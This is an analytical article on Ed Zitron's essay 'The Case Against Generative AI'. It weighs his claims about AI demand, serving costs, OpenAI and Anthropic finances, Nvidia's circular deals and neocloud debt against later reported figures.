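# Ed Zitron's "The Case Against Generative AI" and its forecasts of collapse

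## The essay and its argument

"The Case Against Generative AI" is an essay by Ed Zitron, an English writer and public relations executive, about the finances of generative AI, software that produces text, images, video or computer code on request. Zitron published it on 29 September 2025 in his newsletter, Where's Your Ed At. At about 18,500 words, it was then his longest issue, and he announced a four-part version for his podcast, Better Offline, to begin the next day. Zitron argues that investment in generative AI is a bubble that "will inevitably (and violently) collapse in the near future".

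Zitron came to the subject from outside finance and engineering. He wrote about OpenAI's nonprofit structure for Scientific American in *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*. The magazine's author note identified him as chief executive of EZPR, a public relations agency for technology and business clients. By March 2024, when The Nation published *Silicon Valley Deserves Your Anger, With Ed Zitron*, he was also hosting Better Offline. *The Man Calling Bullshit on the AI Boom* (Molloy, 2025), a profile published a week before the essay, says that he runs his firm from Las Vegas and that his newsletter started with 300 readers. In *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble*, from July 2025, Zitron wrote that he held no stocks and no short positions (bets that a share price will fall).

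### From one company to an industry

In *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble*, a podcast interview for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Bateman and Zitron, 2025), Zitron recalls November 2023, when the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff's devotion to Altman struck him as cult-like, and he looked for earnings that might explain it. He found that the big technology companies talked constantly about AI but rarely mentioned what they earned from it. In July 2024, the technology news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI could lose $5 billion that year.

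Zitron responded the following week in *How Does OpenAI Survive?* with five conditions that OpenAI would have to meet to last longer than two years. It would have to manage its relationship with Microsoft, which was its main backer, its supplier of computing and a competitor. It would have to raise more money than any startup in history, and keep doing so. It would need a breakthrough that made its models drastically cheaper to build and run, and another that made possible uses nobody had yet thought of. Those uses would then have to create new jobs and automate old ones on a scale that justified the investment. Zitron called the company untenable in its current form, but wrote that he was not predicting certain collapse, that he expected OpenAI to raise another very large round, and that he might be wrong.

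Zitron became less cautious over the next fourteen months. In *The Subprime AI Crisis*, published in Where's Your Ed At later in 2024, he estimated that OpenAI needed between $3 billion and $10 billion to survive. The title refers to his fear, which he still held when he spoke to Carnegie, that startups are building products on AI sold below cost and that their bills will rise sharply once the sellers charge what the computing really costs. In *OpenAI Is A Bad Business*, published there that autumn, he expected the company to close its latest funding round but saw no path to profit after it. In February 2025, in *The Generative AI Con*, he called the technology "one of the most craven cons of the 21st century", though he conceded that some people found uses for it.

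By September 2025, the main change was the size of the promises. The worry in 2024 was OpenAI's annual loss of $5 billion. In the weeks before the essay appeared, OpenAI agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from the software company Oracle and announced an arrangement with the chipmaker Nvidia worth up to $100 billion.

### The companies and the vocabulary

OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, build large language models, which generate text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. The companies first train a model on masses of data. Running the model to answer users is called inference, and its cost recurs with every question. Training and inference both need GPUs, a type of chip whose market Nvidia dominates. The GPUs sit in data centres, whose size the industry measures in gigawatts, a unit of electrical power. The largest buyers of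 GPUs include the hyperscalers, which are very large cloud companies, chiefly Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Newer firms that mainly rent out AI chips, such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius, are called neoclouds. Capital expenditure, or capex, is what any of these companies spends on long-lived assets, here data centres and chips.

Some of the financial terms are easy to confuse. Annualized revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so the $13 billion that Microsoft reported for AI in January 2025 represented a little over $1 billion in one month, not a full year's sales. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, before subtracting spending on research, training and marketing. A company with a healthy gross margin can therefore still have a large cash burn, which is the cash it spends beyond what it takes in over a period.

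OpenAI spends more cash than it takes in and covers the difference with investors' money. The firms that build data centres for it also borrow, often through private credit, which is lending by investment funds rather than by banks or public bond markets. In a circular deal, a supplier funds a customer that then buys from the supplier. A compute commitment is a contract or announced plan to buy computing capacity in future years, and some are much more binding than others. A company's funding gap is the amount it has promised to pay beyond what its revenue, cash and available investors can cover.

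### Four premises and a forecast

Zitron does not number his premises, and he returns to each of them many times. Put in order, they are these:

1. Demand for generative AI is small, and so is the revenue. Outside OpenAI and Anthropic hardly anyone sells much of it, and Zitron expects that the demand will never arrive.
2. Serving users costs AI companies more than users pay, and the companies cannot fix this. Many subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, while the computing behind their requests varies enormously, and a wrong answer usually means paying for another attempt. Earlier startups could grow at a loss and then pull what Zitron calls the "profit lever". He thinks AI companies have no such lever.
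3. Much of the visible demand is money moving between Nvidia, OpenAI and the cloud companies. Nvidia invests in neoclouds and rents capacity from them, which helps them borrow to buy more Nvidia chips.
4. OpenAI has promised over a trillion dollars, and investors do not have that much to give.

The conclusion is collapse: funding stops, a leading AI company fails, and spending on data centres falls sharply.

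Calling AI a bubble is a weaker claim than that. It means that investment is happening at prices and volumes that eventual earnings will not justify, and low demand and high costs would be enough to establish it. Many people in the industry already agreed that there was a bubble. Zitron lists Altman, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, among those who had said so. But a bubble can deflate slowly, with investors taking poor returns for years and without any major bankruptcies.

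Zitron's forecast that the bubble will collapse depends on investors running out of money, because a company that loses money can survive as long as somebody covers the loss. It also depends on his claims that demand will stay small and that the losses cannot be fixed. If revenue grows quickly enough, or computing becomes cheap enough, the funding gap will close before investors run out of money. Zitron more or less grants this in the Carnegie interview. When Bateman asked what would change his mind, Zitron named a way of running models for a tiny fraction of a cent per query, and added that he did not expect it.

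In Zitron's argument, the circular deals explain why chip sales and contracts look like strong demand if, as he believes, there is little, and how one company's trouble could spread to the others. OpenAI could run out of money even if there were no such deals. A supplier may also fund a customer who then prospers, so circular deals alone do not show that any company is about to fail.

The data scientist Max Woolf, quoted on Simon Willison's blog in 2025, argued that large language models would survive OpenAI's failure because they are already useful and some demand for them will always exist. Zitron can accept that, since his conclusion concerns firms and their funding. His argument does require OpenAI's failure to reduce spending elsewhere. He bases that claim on OpenAI's share of the industry, estimating that its revenue and computing bills together came to about half of all AI revenue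 in 2025.

Timing is the weakest part of the argument, because none of the premises contains a date. A company that burns B dollars a year and can draw on K dollars of capital lasts K/B years. Zitron's evidence on demand and cost concerns B, but K depends on how much investors are willing to provide, which can rise or fall. A company that burns $20 billion a year and has $40 billion to draw on lasts two years. If investors add another $40 billion, it lasts four, even though its annual losses haven't changed. OpenAI's investors had already begun to extend its funding in this way. In July 2024 Zitron guessed that the company would need $20 billion over two years just to survive. By September 2025 it had arranged a $40 billion round, of which he counted $10 billion as paid.

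Zitron opens the essay with this difficulty. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, had told him that there was not enough capital for all the data centres OpenAI had promised, but enough to carry on "for at least a little while longer". Zitron never defines "the near future". The closest he comes to a date is an investor's estimate that venture capital, the money that funds startups, would run out in six quarters at the current pace. He named dates elsewhere, and the programmer Dan Luu checked them in 2026 in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. In *Premium: Bursting Bubbles*, Zitron (2026) complains that people who call a bubble early are told that "being early is the same thing as being wrong". That objection does not answer the claim that AI companies lose money, but it does count against a forecast of collapse in the near future.

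He seems to use "violently" to mean mainly stock market losses. Nvidia made up 7% to 8% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and Zitron expects small investors and people with retirement accounts to suffer when it falls. Despite the talk of a "fiery apocalypse", he writes that the damage would be bad but less systemic than in the 2008 financial crisis or the pandemic. He also told Bateman that he had never predicted the failure of any hyperscaler.

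### Jobs as outputs

Zitron bases his claim that demand will never arrive, despite hundreds of millions of users, on a view of work. Generative AI turns a request into an output, and in his view, selling it as a replacement for employees treats a job as a series of requests and outputs. He argues that chief executives find this easy to believe because they are so far from the work that they see only the output. He cites a Harvard study in which chief executives spent a quarter of their time on "people and relationships" and 21% on "strategy", and remarks that nobody can describe the best-paid job in the company, while everyone else's job supposedly comes down to a product.

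Zitron's counterexamples come from ordinary jobs. A hairdresser has to work with the condition of a particular person's hair and a preference the client may be unable to put into words. A programmer adding a feature has to consider how it fits with the existing code, what it might break, and whether somebody else will be able to change it later. Zitron argues that most jobs consist largely of such judgements, and that an employer who buys only the output does not get the judgement that made it good.

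Zitron allows exceptions. Drawing on the journalist Brian Merchant's reporting, he writes that machine translation has pushed down translators' pay and driven some out of the field or into bankruptcy, and he has heard similar accounts from art directors and copy editors. Clients in these trades will often accept a mediocre result. He blames the clients and managers more than the software.

Programming is a harder case for Zitron because language models do write code. He asked three experienced software engineers about it. Carl Brown told him that models handle single blocks of code well, even very difficult ones, but lose track of how the blocks connect in a large program. He compared a model to a slightly below-average computer science graduate who never learns how the company does things. Nik Suresh said he had to read every line to check it, and that describing the task precisely enough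 was often more work than writing the code. Colt Voege called the model a clever intern who cannot learn, but still thought it useful at $200 a month.

Zitron concludes from this that language models will never replace software engineers, which goes well beyond what the three of them established. How much code a model could keep track of and how often it erred were specific to the models of 2025, and models kept improving. Luu counts Zitron's later denials of that improvement among his plain factual errors.

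The inference from work to demand is also weak. A tool can be worth its fee because it saves an employee time, as Voege's intern does, without replacing anybody. In July 2024 Zitron wrote that OpenAI would need to replace whole chunks of the labour force to reach $10 billion a year in revenue. The 2025 essay quotes a projection of $13 billion for that year, which he thought the company was running behind, and denies that AI was replacing white-collar workers at scale. If both statements are right, OpenAI was approaching his threshold without the mass replacement he had thought necessary.

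### Early reception

Zitron writes for readers new to the subject, explaining terms such as "GPU" and "stock split." He also addresses journalists directly, angry that they repeat what AI companies tell them. The week after publication, the technology site Ars Technica held a live conversation with him about whether there was an AI bubble and when it might burst. Edwards (2025), in *Ars Live recap*, introduces him as one of the most vocal critics of AI in technology.

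In the Carnegie interview of 21 November 2025, Bateman pressed Zitron harder, asking whether a listener had to think poorly of the technology to believe there was a bubble. Zitron said that language models were not a bad idea on their face, but that their costs outweighed any hope one might have for them. Bateman, who was newly married, said he had used ChatGPT to work out whether to file taxes jointly, a question that tax software could not answer and that did not seem worth an accountant's fee. Zitron called this the next generation of search and said that relying on it for taxes terrified him. Neither persuaded the other. Bateman found the product valuable already and could imagine paying more for a better one, whereas Zitron thought that models had stopped improving and that no such use could repay hundreds of billions of dollars. Yet Bateman worried more about a crash, because so much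 of the stock market's value sat in so few companies.

In *Ed Zitron on big tech, backlash, boom and bust*, a January 2026 interview for The Guardian, Rose (2026) describes Zitron as a cult figure who is no longer an outsider. Some writers who shared the concern about spending were less pleased to have him as its spokesman. *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) collects several reactions, including two posts by the technology blogger Nick Heer, who calls Zitron's articles impenetrable walls of text whose sheer volume feels like substance. Heer also thinks people remember a milder argument than the one Zitron makes. He says financial experts and other journalists had raised plenty of doubts about the cost of the data centres and the value of the companies, but that Zitron's writing is far more incendiary and conspiratorial.

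## Demand for AI and the cost of serving users

Zitron often makes three claims about demand and cost together: AI revenue is small, each user costs more to serve than the user pays, and AI companies lose money overall. Losing money on each user guarantees an overall loss, but an overall loss can have other causes, and small revenue proves neither. A company's operating result is R − S − F, where R is revenue, S is the cost of serving customers, and F is everything else, mainly research, training, marketing and administration. If S is larger than R, adding typical customers increases the loss. If S is smaller than R, the company can still lose billions because F is large, but enough growth will cover F unless F grows just as fast. Zitron's belief that the losses cannot be fixed depends heavily on S being larger than R.

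### Revenue in 2025 and 2026

Zitron's essay gives three totals for the industry's 2025 revenue. Early on, he puts it at $44 billion. Later he corrects an older estimate from $40 billion to $55 billion, including $35 billion from the big technology companies, and adds $6.1 billion for neoclouds to reach about $61 billion. Elsewhere he counts the neoclouds as part of the $55 billion. He writes that the correction hardly changes his thesis, which is fair, since he put the year's spending on data centres at $400 billion to $500 billion.

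The totals also include some money twice. About $10 billion of Microsoft's $13 billion in AI revenue was OpenAI's payment for computing, and OpenAI's own sales are in the total too. The people and businesses that used AI therefore paid less than $61 billion, which strengthens Zitron's claim about 2025.

Zitron's best evidence of weak demand concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for Word, Excel and other office programs that costs $30 a month on top of the ordinary subscription. A source told him that in August 2025 it had about eight million active paying users, counted as those who had taken one action in 28 days. That was 1.8% of 440 million subscribers. Zitron allowed for another four million unused licences that companies had bought, which raised the share to 2.7%. Even at full price, the eight million users would bring in only $2.88 billion a year, and Microsoft was offering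 discounts. He concluded that no company could sell AI if Microsoft couldn't.

That inference proved wrong within months. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had annualized revenue of nearly $400 million at the end of July 2025, or $33 million a month, and Zitron asked whether that was all. By February 2026, its annualized revenue had passed $2.5 billion, or more than $200 million a month, according to an analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Anthropic annualizes revenue by multiplying 28 days of usage sales by 13 and a month of subscriptions by 12, according to Reuters Breakingviews, quoted in Willison (2026).

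Anthropic's actual sales became public in October 2026, when it filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus that an American company publishes before it first sells shares to the public. It filed an amended version a week later. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, including $17 billion in the third quarter. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic alone would take in $68 billion a year, more than Zitron's largest total for the whole industry in 2025. Zitron told Vanity Fair in 2026 that this was a $30-billion-a-year industry, but Anthropic alone took in more than that in nine months.

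OpenAI also did better than Zitron expected. He estimated that it had taken in at most $6.26 billion by late September 2025, but it took in $13.07 billion over the full year, slightly more than it had projected.

When Bateman suggested in the Carnegie Endowment interview that Anthropic sold mainly to businesses, Zitron called this a myth, arguing that no AI company broke down its revenue by customer. The prospectus provides some of that detail. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that Anthropic had 11,900 business customers worth more than $100,000 a year each, up from 950 at the end of September 2025. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, notes that the five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

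By late 2026, Zitron's claim that the demand was "never, ever arriving" was plainly wrong, but it was still unclear whether demand would grow enough to pay for the data centres. Anthropic's revenue rose by almost 150% between the first and second quarters of 2026, and by 46% between the second and third. Growth of 46% in a quarter is still extraordinary, but a company that bought chips expecting the earlier rate to continue would have too many.

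### Zitron's doubts about Anthropic's figures

Zitron mostly disputed these numbers. In *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle*, a May 2026 issue of his newsletter Where's Your Ed At, he argued that the $4.8 billion Anthropic reported for the first quarter did not fit its earlier announcements. The company had claimed annualized revenue of $14 billion on 12 February, or $1.17 billion a month, and $19 billion on 3 March. He suggested that Anthropic might be booking annual commitments early.

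Fast growth explains Anthropic's reported first-quarter revenue of $4.8 billion well enough. Zitron elsewhere put the company's monthly revenue at $700 million in December 2025 and $2.3 billion to $2.5 billion in April 2026, in a passage quoted in The Argument's April 2026 critique, *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*. Steady growth between those months would give about $4 billion for the first quarter, or about $5 billion if the April figure was really a run rate based on March's sales. The reported figure lies between these two estimates.

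In an earlier attempt, in March 2026, Zitron made a simpler mistake by getting dates wrong. He added up Anthropic's published run rates, got $3.6 billion for 2025, and took this as a sign that something was wrong. The journalist Timothy B. Lee checked the spreadsheet, and Luu quotes his findings. Zitron had left out 1 to 10 February, counted 1 to 10 March twice, treated the two months from 21 August to 21 October as one month, and skipped the rest of October. Another reader noticed that the spreadsheet included a 30 February. Lee found that the numbers made sense once he had corrected the dates.

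The missing month matters most because Anthropic's revenue was growing, so the later months were the largest. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $16.95 billion. Combined with the growth rate in the title, that implies about $460 million a month in the same quarter of 2025. Leaving out one such month omits revenue equal to about an eighth of Zitron's total.

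A sworn statement by Anthropic's finance chief that month added to the suspicion. He put the company's revenue to date at "exceeding $5 billion", which flyingpenguin's *Where’s Ed* contrasts with the $19 billion that Anthropic was quoting in public. Both figures can be true, because the first is a minimum for all the revenue the company had ever earned and the second is about $1.6 billion of monthly sales multiplied by twelve.

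### Programming tools

Zitron called coding "basically the only obvious use case" for language models, but he thought little of the companies selling it. The most successful startup he could find was Anysphere, maker of the programming tool Cursor, with annualized revenue of $500 million. According to Luu, he also claimed that Cursor had no realistic buyer. In June 2026 SpaceX exercised its right to buy the company for $60 billion, as Garfinkle (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*. The deal shows that Cursor had a buyer, but not what it will earn. People who believe in a bubble would point to the price, which is 120 times the annualized revenue Zitron cited.

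Zitron's claim that models will never replace software engineers has not been disproved, but his reasons for it have weakened. The engineers he consulted in 2025 had found that models lost track of large programs. By the second half of 2026, coding agents were writing programs, running them and correcting the errors themselves. Luu describes using such agents to build a new engine for searching text by pattern, with its own compiler, and to fit it into an existing search tool. This took minutes of human time, and Luu thinks that experts would previously have charged over a million dollars for it. Carl Brown had compared models to a slightly below-average graduate, and this work is well beyond that level. An experienced programmer still chose the project and judged the result, so the example shows one engineer doing the work of several. Employers might use the time saved to hire fewer engineers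 or to order more software. Zitron's claim has no deadline, so it could still be proved wrong at any time.

### The $50,000 subscriber

Zitron's main evidence that companies lose money on users also comes from Claude Code. Subscribers paid a flat fee of $20, $100 or $200 a month and could use the tool until they reached a limit. Other customers paid by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. A program called CCusage showed subscribers what their month's tokens would have cost at the per-token price, and many found it was far more than their fee.

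Anthropic charges more for a token than it spends producing it, so Zitron assumed a gross margin of 55%, close to the 60% figure that leaked later. On that assumption, tokens that sell for a dollar cost Anthropic 45 cents, and a subscriber paying $200 a month becomes unprofitable after using about $444 worth of tokens (200 divided by 0.45). Zitron found at least 20 accounts whose costs ranged from 130% to 3,084% of the subscription. The leader of a public ranking had used $51,291 worth of tokens in a month, which by the same method cost Anthropic about $23,000, or 115 times a $200 fee. Zitron rounds the usage to $50,000 and the cost to $25,000, and says this one man used up the monthly payments of 125 subscribers.

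The calculation shows that some subscribers were very unprofitable. Zitron also writes that "every user loses you money", but his sample can't support this because it consists of people who tracked and published their usage, some of them in a competition to use the most. If an ordinary $200 subscriber uses $100 worth of tokens, serving that person costs $45 and leaves $155, so about 148 such subscribers cover the loss on the man at the top of the ranking. The Argument compares this to an all-you-can-eat restaurant, which loses money on the hungriest guests and makes it back on everyone else.

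The 55% margin conflicts with Zitron's conclusion, because the margin would be negative if every user lost Anthropic money. A company with a 55% margin across its business spends an average of 45 cents on serving for every dollar that customers pay, and that average includes the heavy users.

Lawrence Hecht objected that AI companies can adjust their prices and limits. Zitron answers that weekly limits had not solved the problem, and he theorizes that models sometimes ignore limits altogether. But he also describes companies doing what Hecht suggests. After OpenAI and Anthropic raised prices for business customers, Cursor and the coding startup Replit changed theirs, and one Replit customer reported spending $1,000 in a week. Customers complained loudly, and some may have left, but the sellers had found a way to pass on the cost. A customer who pays by the token can't use $50,000 worth for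 $200, and MarketWatch reported that by the third quarter of 2026 most of Anthropic's revenue came from token use and a smaller part from subscriptions.

Zitron also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Microsoft lost more than $20 a month on the average user of GitHub Copilot, its programming assistant, and as much as $80 on some. The New Stack, a technology publication, found that the figure was two years old, which is a long time in this business. The Argument estimates that by April 2026 the cost of output matching the quality of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, had fallen to about a thousandth of its original level. Newer tools use many more tokens for each task, which cancels some of the saving, so only a company's accounts can show whether it makes money serving users.

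### OpenAI's leaked accounts

In June 2026 a source gave Zitron OpenAI's audited financial statements, which the Financial Times verified. Zitron published the main figures in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*.

| Billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
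| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |

The eightfold increase in the title refers to the rise in OpenAI's net loss from $5.09 billion to $38.53 billion. Much of the second figure comes from a $41.55 billion noncash charge for the changing value of investors' rights to convert their stakes or buy shares. OpenAI then allocated part of the total loss to other holders, which reduced its own share to $38.53 billion. The operating loss, which excludes the charge and the allocation, rose to 2.4 times its 2024 level, while revenue rose to 3.5 times.

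Cost of revenue is the S in the formula. Gross margin, which is revenue minus this cost, divided by revenue, was 28% in 2024 (1.05 out of 3.70) and 43% in 2025 (5.57 out of 13.07). The journalist Garrison Lovely made this calculation two days after the leak. Lovely (2026) argues in *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* that Zitron's case depends on AI companies losing money even on paying customers, because growth brings bankruptcy closer only if they do. He quotes Zitron saying in November 2025 that inference alone cost OpenAI two or three times its revenue. In the accounts, the cost of revenue was 57% of revenue in 2025. The margin on the revenue OpenAI added between 2024 and 2025 was about 48%.

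The margin might be lower if it included the cost of serving people who use ChatGPT for free, who are most of its users. OpenAI could book the computing for free users as a cost of revenue, or as marketing on the grounds that free use attracts subscribers, and the published figures do not show which it does. Its bills from Microsoft, which supplied much of its computing, suggest how much it might count as marketing. In 2025, OpenAI booked $6.05 billion of these bills as cost of revenue and $527 million as sales and marketing. Counting the $527 million as a cost of serving users would lower the margin from 43% to 39%. OpenAI also rented computing from other suppliers, so the amount booked as marketing could be larger. At the extreme, if the whole $5.73 billion marketing budget went on free users, serving everybody would have cost $13.23 billion, slightly more than revenue.

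Paying customers as a group bring in more revenue than they cost to serve, whether or not the cost of revenue includes free users. If it leaves free users out, the 43% is the margin on paying customers, and if it includes them, the margin on paying customers is higher. Lovely is therefore right about the group, though some paying customers surely cost more to serve than they pay.

Zitron is right that OpenAI was losing a great deal of money. Research and development alone cost more than the company's revenue. At a 43% margin, OpenAI would have needed about $62 billion in sales to cover its other 2025 expenses, nearly five times its actual sales, and those expenses were rising. OpenAI also can't treat training as a one-time cost. The research group Epoch AI, whose analysis The Argument summarizes, found that OpenAI made money serving its GPT-5 model but replaced it before earning back the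 cost of developing it. A company that must keep training new models to hold its customers has to pay for them out of its gross margin, and OpenAI's 2025 margin fell far short of covering them.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic came much closer. According to Nolan, its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 13.5 times as much as a year earlier, and its operating loss was $693 million, down from $2.1 billion. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used. Tully puts the surplus at about $3.45 billion after the $482 million Anthropic spent on long-lived assets.

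The same prospectus shows a net loss of $80.7 billion for those six months, one of the largest any company has reported. Of this, $72.4 billion came from convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's value rose, so did the value of the shares it owed, and accounting rules required it to record the increase as a loss, although no cash left the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, regards the notes as effectively converted already and calls Anthropic profitable.

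Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, then an operating loss of $567 million in the third after spending $5 billion on short-term computing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Over nine months, its operating losses came to $1.26 billion, or about 4% of revenue. Cash flow stayed positive over the same period, at $6.6 billion, according to the research firm Sacra.

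Anthropic's spending on computing also gives an upper limit on the computing cost of serving its users. Revenue was 2.08 times the company's bill for computing and infrastructure in the second quarter and 1.72 times in the third. Sacra warns that this ratio is not a gross margin, since the bill covers more than answering customers' requests. Including those other expenses makes the ratio a cautious test of Zitron's claim. Even if Anthropic had used all of that computing to serve customers and none to train models, it would have spent 58 cents for each dollar they paid in the third quarter. Other costs of serving customers, such as support staff, would have to be very large to use up the remaining 42 cents.

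The third-quarter loss lends some support to Zitron's case. Anthropic paid extra for computing at short notice, which turned a profit into a loss even though revenue grew by nearly half in three months. Anthropic seems to have had more customers than it had capacity to serve, the reverse of the problem Zitron described in 2025. But the loss also shows how thin the profit was, and Anthropic had by then committed $895.4 billion to future computing and infrastructure.

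## Circular deals and data-centre debt

Zitron's third premise is that Nvidia pays for much of the demand for its own chips through circular deals. An investment in a customer is circular when both sides expect the money to come back as orders. Companies often invest in their customers without that expectation, and the customer spends most of the money on wages, rent and other suppliers.

A supplier can also lend to a customer, as carmakers do when they finance the cars they sell. The borrower then owes fixed repayments, and a sensible lender checks that the borrower has income from elsewhere. A supplier that instead buys shares in its customer has no right to repayment and recovers its money only if the customer prospers. In fraudulent related-party sales, companies under common control bill each other for unneeded or nonexistent goods and hide the connection from investors. Nvidia, by contrast,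 delivers working chips and discloses its main commitments. Zitron calls Nvidia's agreement with OpenAI a farce, but his argument does not depend on the deal being fraudulent.

A circular deal becomes harmful if the buyer has no outside customers, because its orders then stop when the supplier stops funding it. It is also harmful if lenders have relied on the supplier's promises, because the buyer's failure then weakens the supplier, which was supposed to cover the lenders' losses.

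### The $100 billion announcement

On 22 September 2025, a week before Zitron's essay, OpenAI (2025) announced a letter of intent with Nvidia. OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI "progressively as each gigawatt is deployed". Nvidia would pay in $10 billion instalments and receive non-voting shares. The first payment depended on a definitive purchase agreement for the first gigawatt, according to Data Center Frontier's *NVIDIA and OpenAI Forge $100B Alliance to Power the Next AI Revolution*.

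The two companies planned to use Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, for the first gigawatt. Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) put the company's sales from a gigawatt of Vera Rubin at about $40 billion. In one step of the deal, Nvidia would therefore have paid OpenAI $10 billion for shares, and OpenAI, or a company leasing the equipment to it, would have paid Nvidia about $40 billion. Somebody else would have had to supply at least $30 billion, plus the cost of the building. At Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%, the systems would have cost about $10 billion to make.

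If OpenAI then failed and its shares became worthless, Nvidia would still have taken in $20 billion more than it spent, before overheads and tax. The loss would fall on whoever supplied the other $30 billion. If Nvidia had guaranteed that money, it would have lost $10 billion overall. Without a guarantee, the deal resembles a 25% discount that OpenAI pays for in shares, and most of the purchase still depends on outside money.

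Zitron objected to headlines that treated the $100 billion as already given. He wrote that OpenAI had received nothing because the companies had not completed the transaction, and that $90 billion of the total depended on data centres whose sites nobody had named. He was right about this. In December, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the companies still had no definitive agreement (Fortune, 2025).

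Nvidia and OpenAI never carried out the plan in their $100 billion letter of intent. On 31 January 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Nvidia would join OpenAI's latest funding round with perhaps "the largest investment we've ever made", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says New OpenAI Investment May Be Largest Yet* (2026). Nvidia took a $30 billion stake instead, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). It did so months before it began shipping the chips for the first gigawatt, although Zitron had written that Nvidia would not send OpenAI a cent if OpenAI couldn't build the data centres.

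The companies had promised that gigawatt for the second half of 2026, which Zitron thought very unlikely. Nvidia started production shipments of Vera Rubin only in August, and it expected the systems to make up about 20% of data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That revenue was $107.6 billion, so if the forecast held, Nvidia sold about $21.5 billion of Vera Rubin systems, or roughly half a gigawatt, to all its customers combined. OpenAI almost certainly did not have a full gigawatt running by the end of that quarter, and neither company appears to have announced one by early December.

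OpenAI still planned to buy Nvidia's chips after the plan to pay for them in steps ended. Kress said in August that OpenAI's existing and planned commitments came to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, more than the 10 in the original announcement.

### The neocloud loop

In his Where's Your Ed At essay, Zitron describes a second loop, in which Nvidia invests in neoclouds and rents back some of their capacity. A neocloud borrows against its contracts and the chips it already owns to buy more Nvidia chips, which it can then borrow against too.

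CoreWeave, the largest example, had $25 billion of debt and expected revenue of $5.35 billion in 2025. At a rate of 10%, interest on that debt would cost $2.5 billion a year, almost half the revenue. Nvidia had bought $250 million of shares when CoreWeave went public and had supplied 15% of its revenue in 2024. In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to buy up to $6.3 billion of any capacity that CoreWeave could not sell to others through 2032. Nvidia pays nothing under this guarantee if CoreWeave finds enough customers, but otherwise it could have to pay an average of about $900 million a year, a sixth of CoreWeave's expected 2025 revenue.

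Nvidia's contract with Lambda shows why lenders value such promises. Nvidia agreed to rent 10,000 GPUs for $1.3 billion over four years, which is $130,000 per chip. Zitron puts the price of a chip at $30,000 to $50,000, or as much as $70,000 for the newest. Lambda must also pay for servers, buildings and electricity, but a lender can expect the rent to cover the price of the chips well before the contract ends. That income depends on Nvidia's ability to pay, and it would be the same even if nobody else wanted the chips.

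Nvidia does have its own uses for the computing. Kress, whom Peddie quotes in *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27*, said that rented capacity supports the company's research, including chip design and the development of its own AI models. Nvidia would therefore pay some of the rent even if it had no interest in helping neoclouds borrow.

Zitron estimated that CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius together had about $850 million of revenue in 2025 from customers other than Nvidia, OpenAI and the largest technology companies, with about $500 million at CoreWeave, $100 million at Lambda and $250 million at Nebius. If those figures are right, the three companies depended on very few buyers. But he excluded far more than circular revenue. Microsoft provided 60% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, and Meta was also a customer. Neither sells CoreWeave its chips, and both can pay from their own large businesses.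 The 15% of CoreWeave's revenue that came from Nvidia is the part that fits the definition of a circular deal.

Microsoft's spending still matters to Zitron's case because Microsoft was renting CoreWeave's computing for OpenAI. Even a neocloud with a reliable customer can therefore depend on a company that is losing billions. Zitron also notes that Microsoft had walked away from some deals earlier in 2025 and could cancel a $17.4 billion contract with Nebius if Nebius missed its delivery dates. Nebius had already used that contract to raise $3 billion to build the data centre it required.

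Zitron's evidence that renting out chips is a bad business in itself is weaker. He writes that Microsoft charged OpenAI $1.30 an hour for an older type of GPU and lost $2.20 an hour on it. But he also cites an estimate from SemiAnalysis, a research firm, that the total cost was $1.46 an hour, which would put the loss at 16 cents an hour.

Lawrence Hecht replied to Zitron that companies commonly invest in their customers and that a neocloud's failure would mainly hurt its shareholders. Shareholders lose first, but CoreWeave's lenders had $25 billion at stake, and how much they would recover depends on what used chips are worth. Zitron compares a GPU's loss of value to a new car's. Kress said on a call that Nvidia's systems are durable and that clouds were using all of them in August 2026. She also said that Vera Rubin produces AI output at a thirty-fifth of the cost of the previous generation.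 If that is even roughly true, lenders holding older chips as security should worry about what those chips will rent for once the shortage ends.

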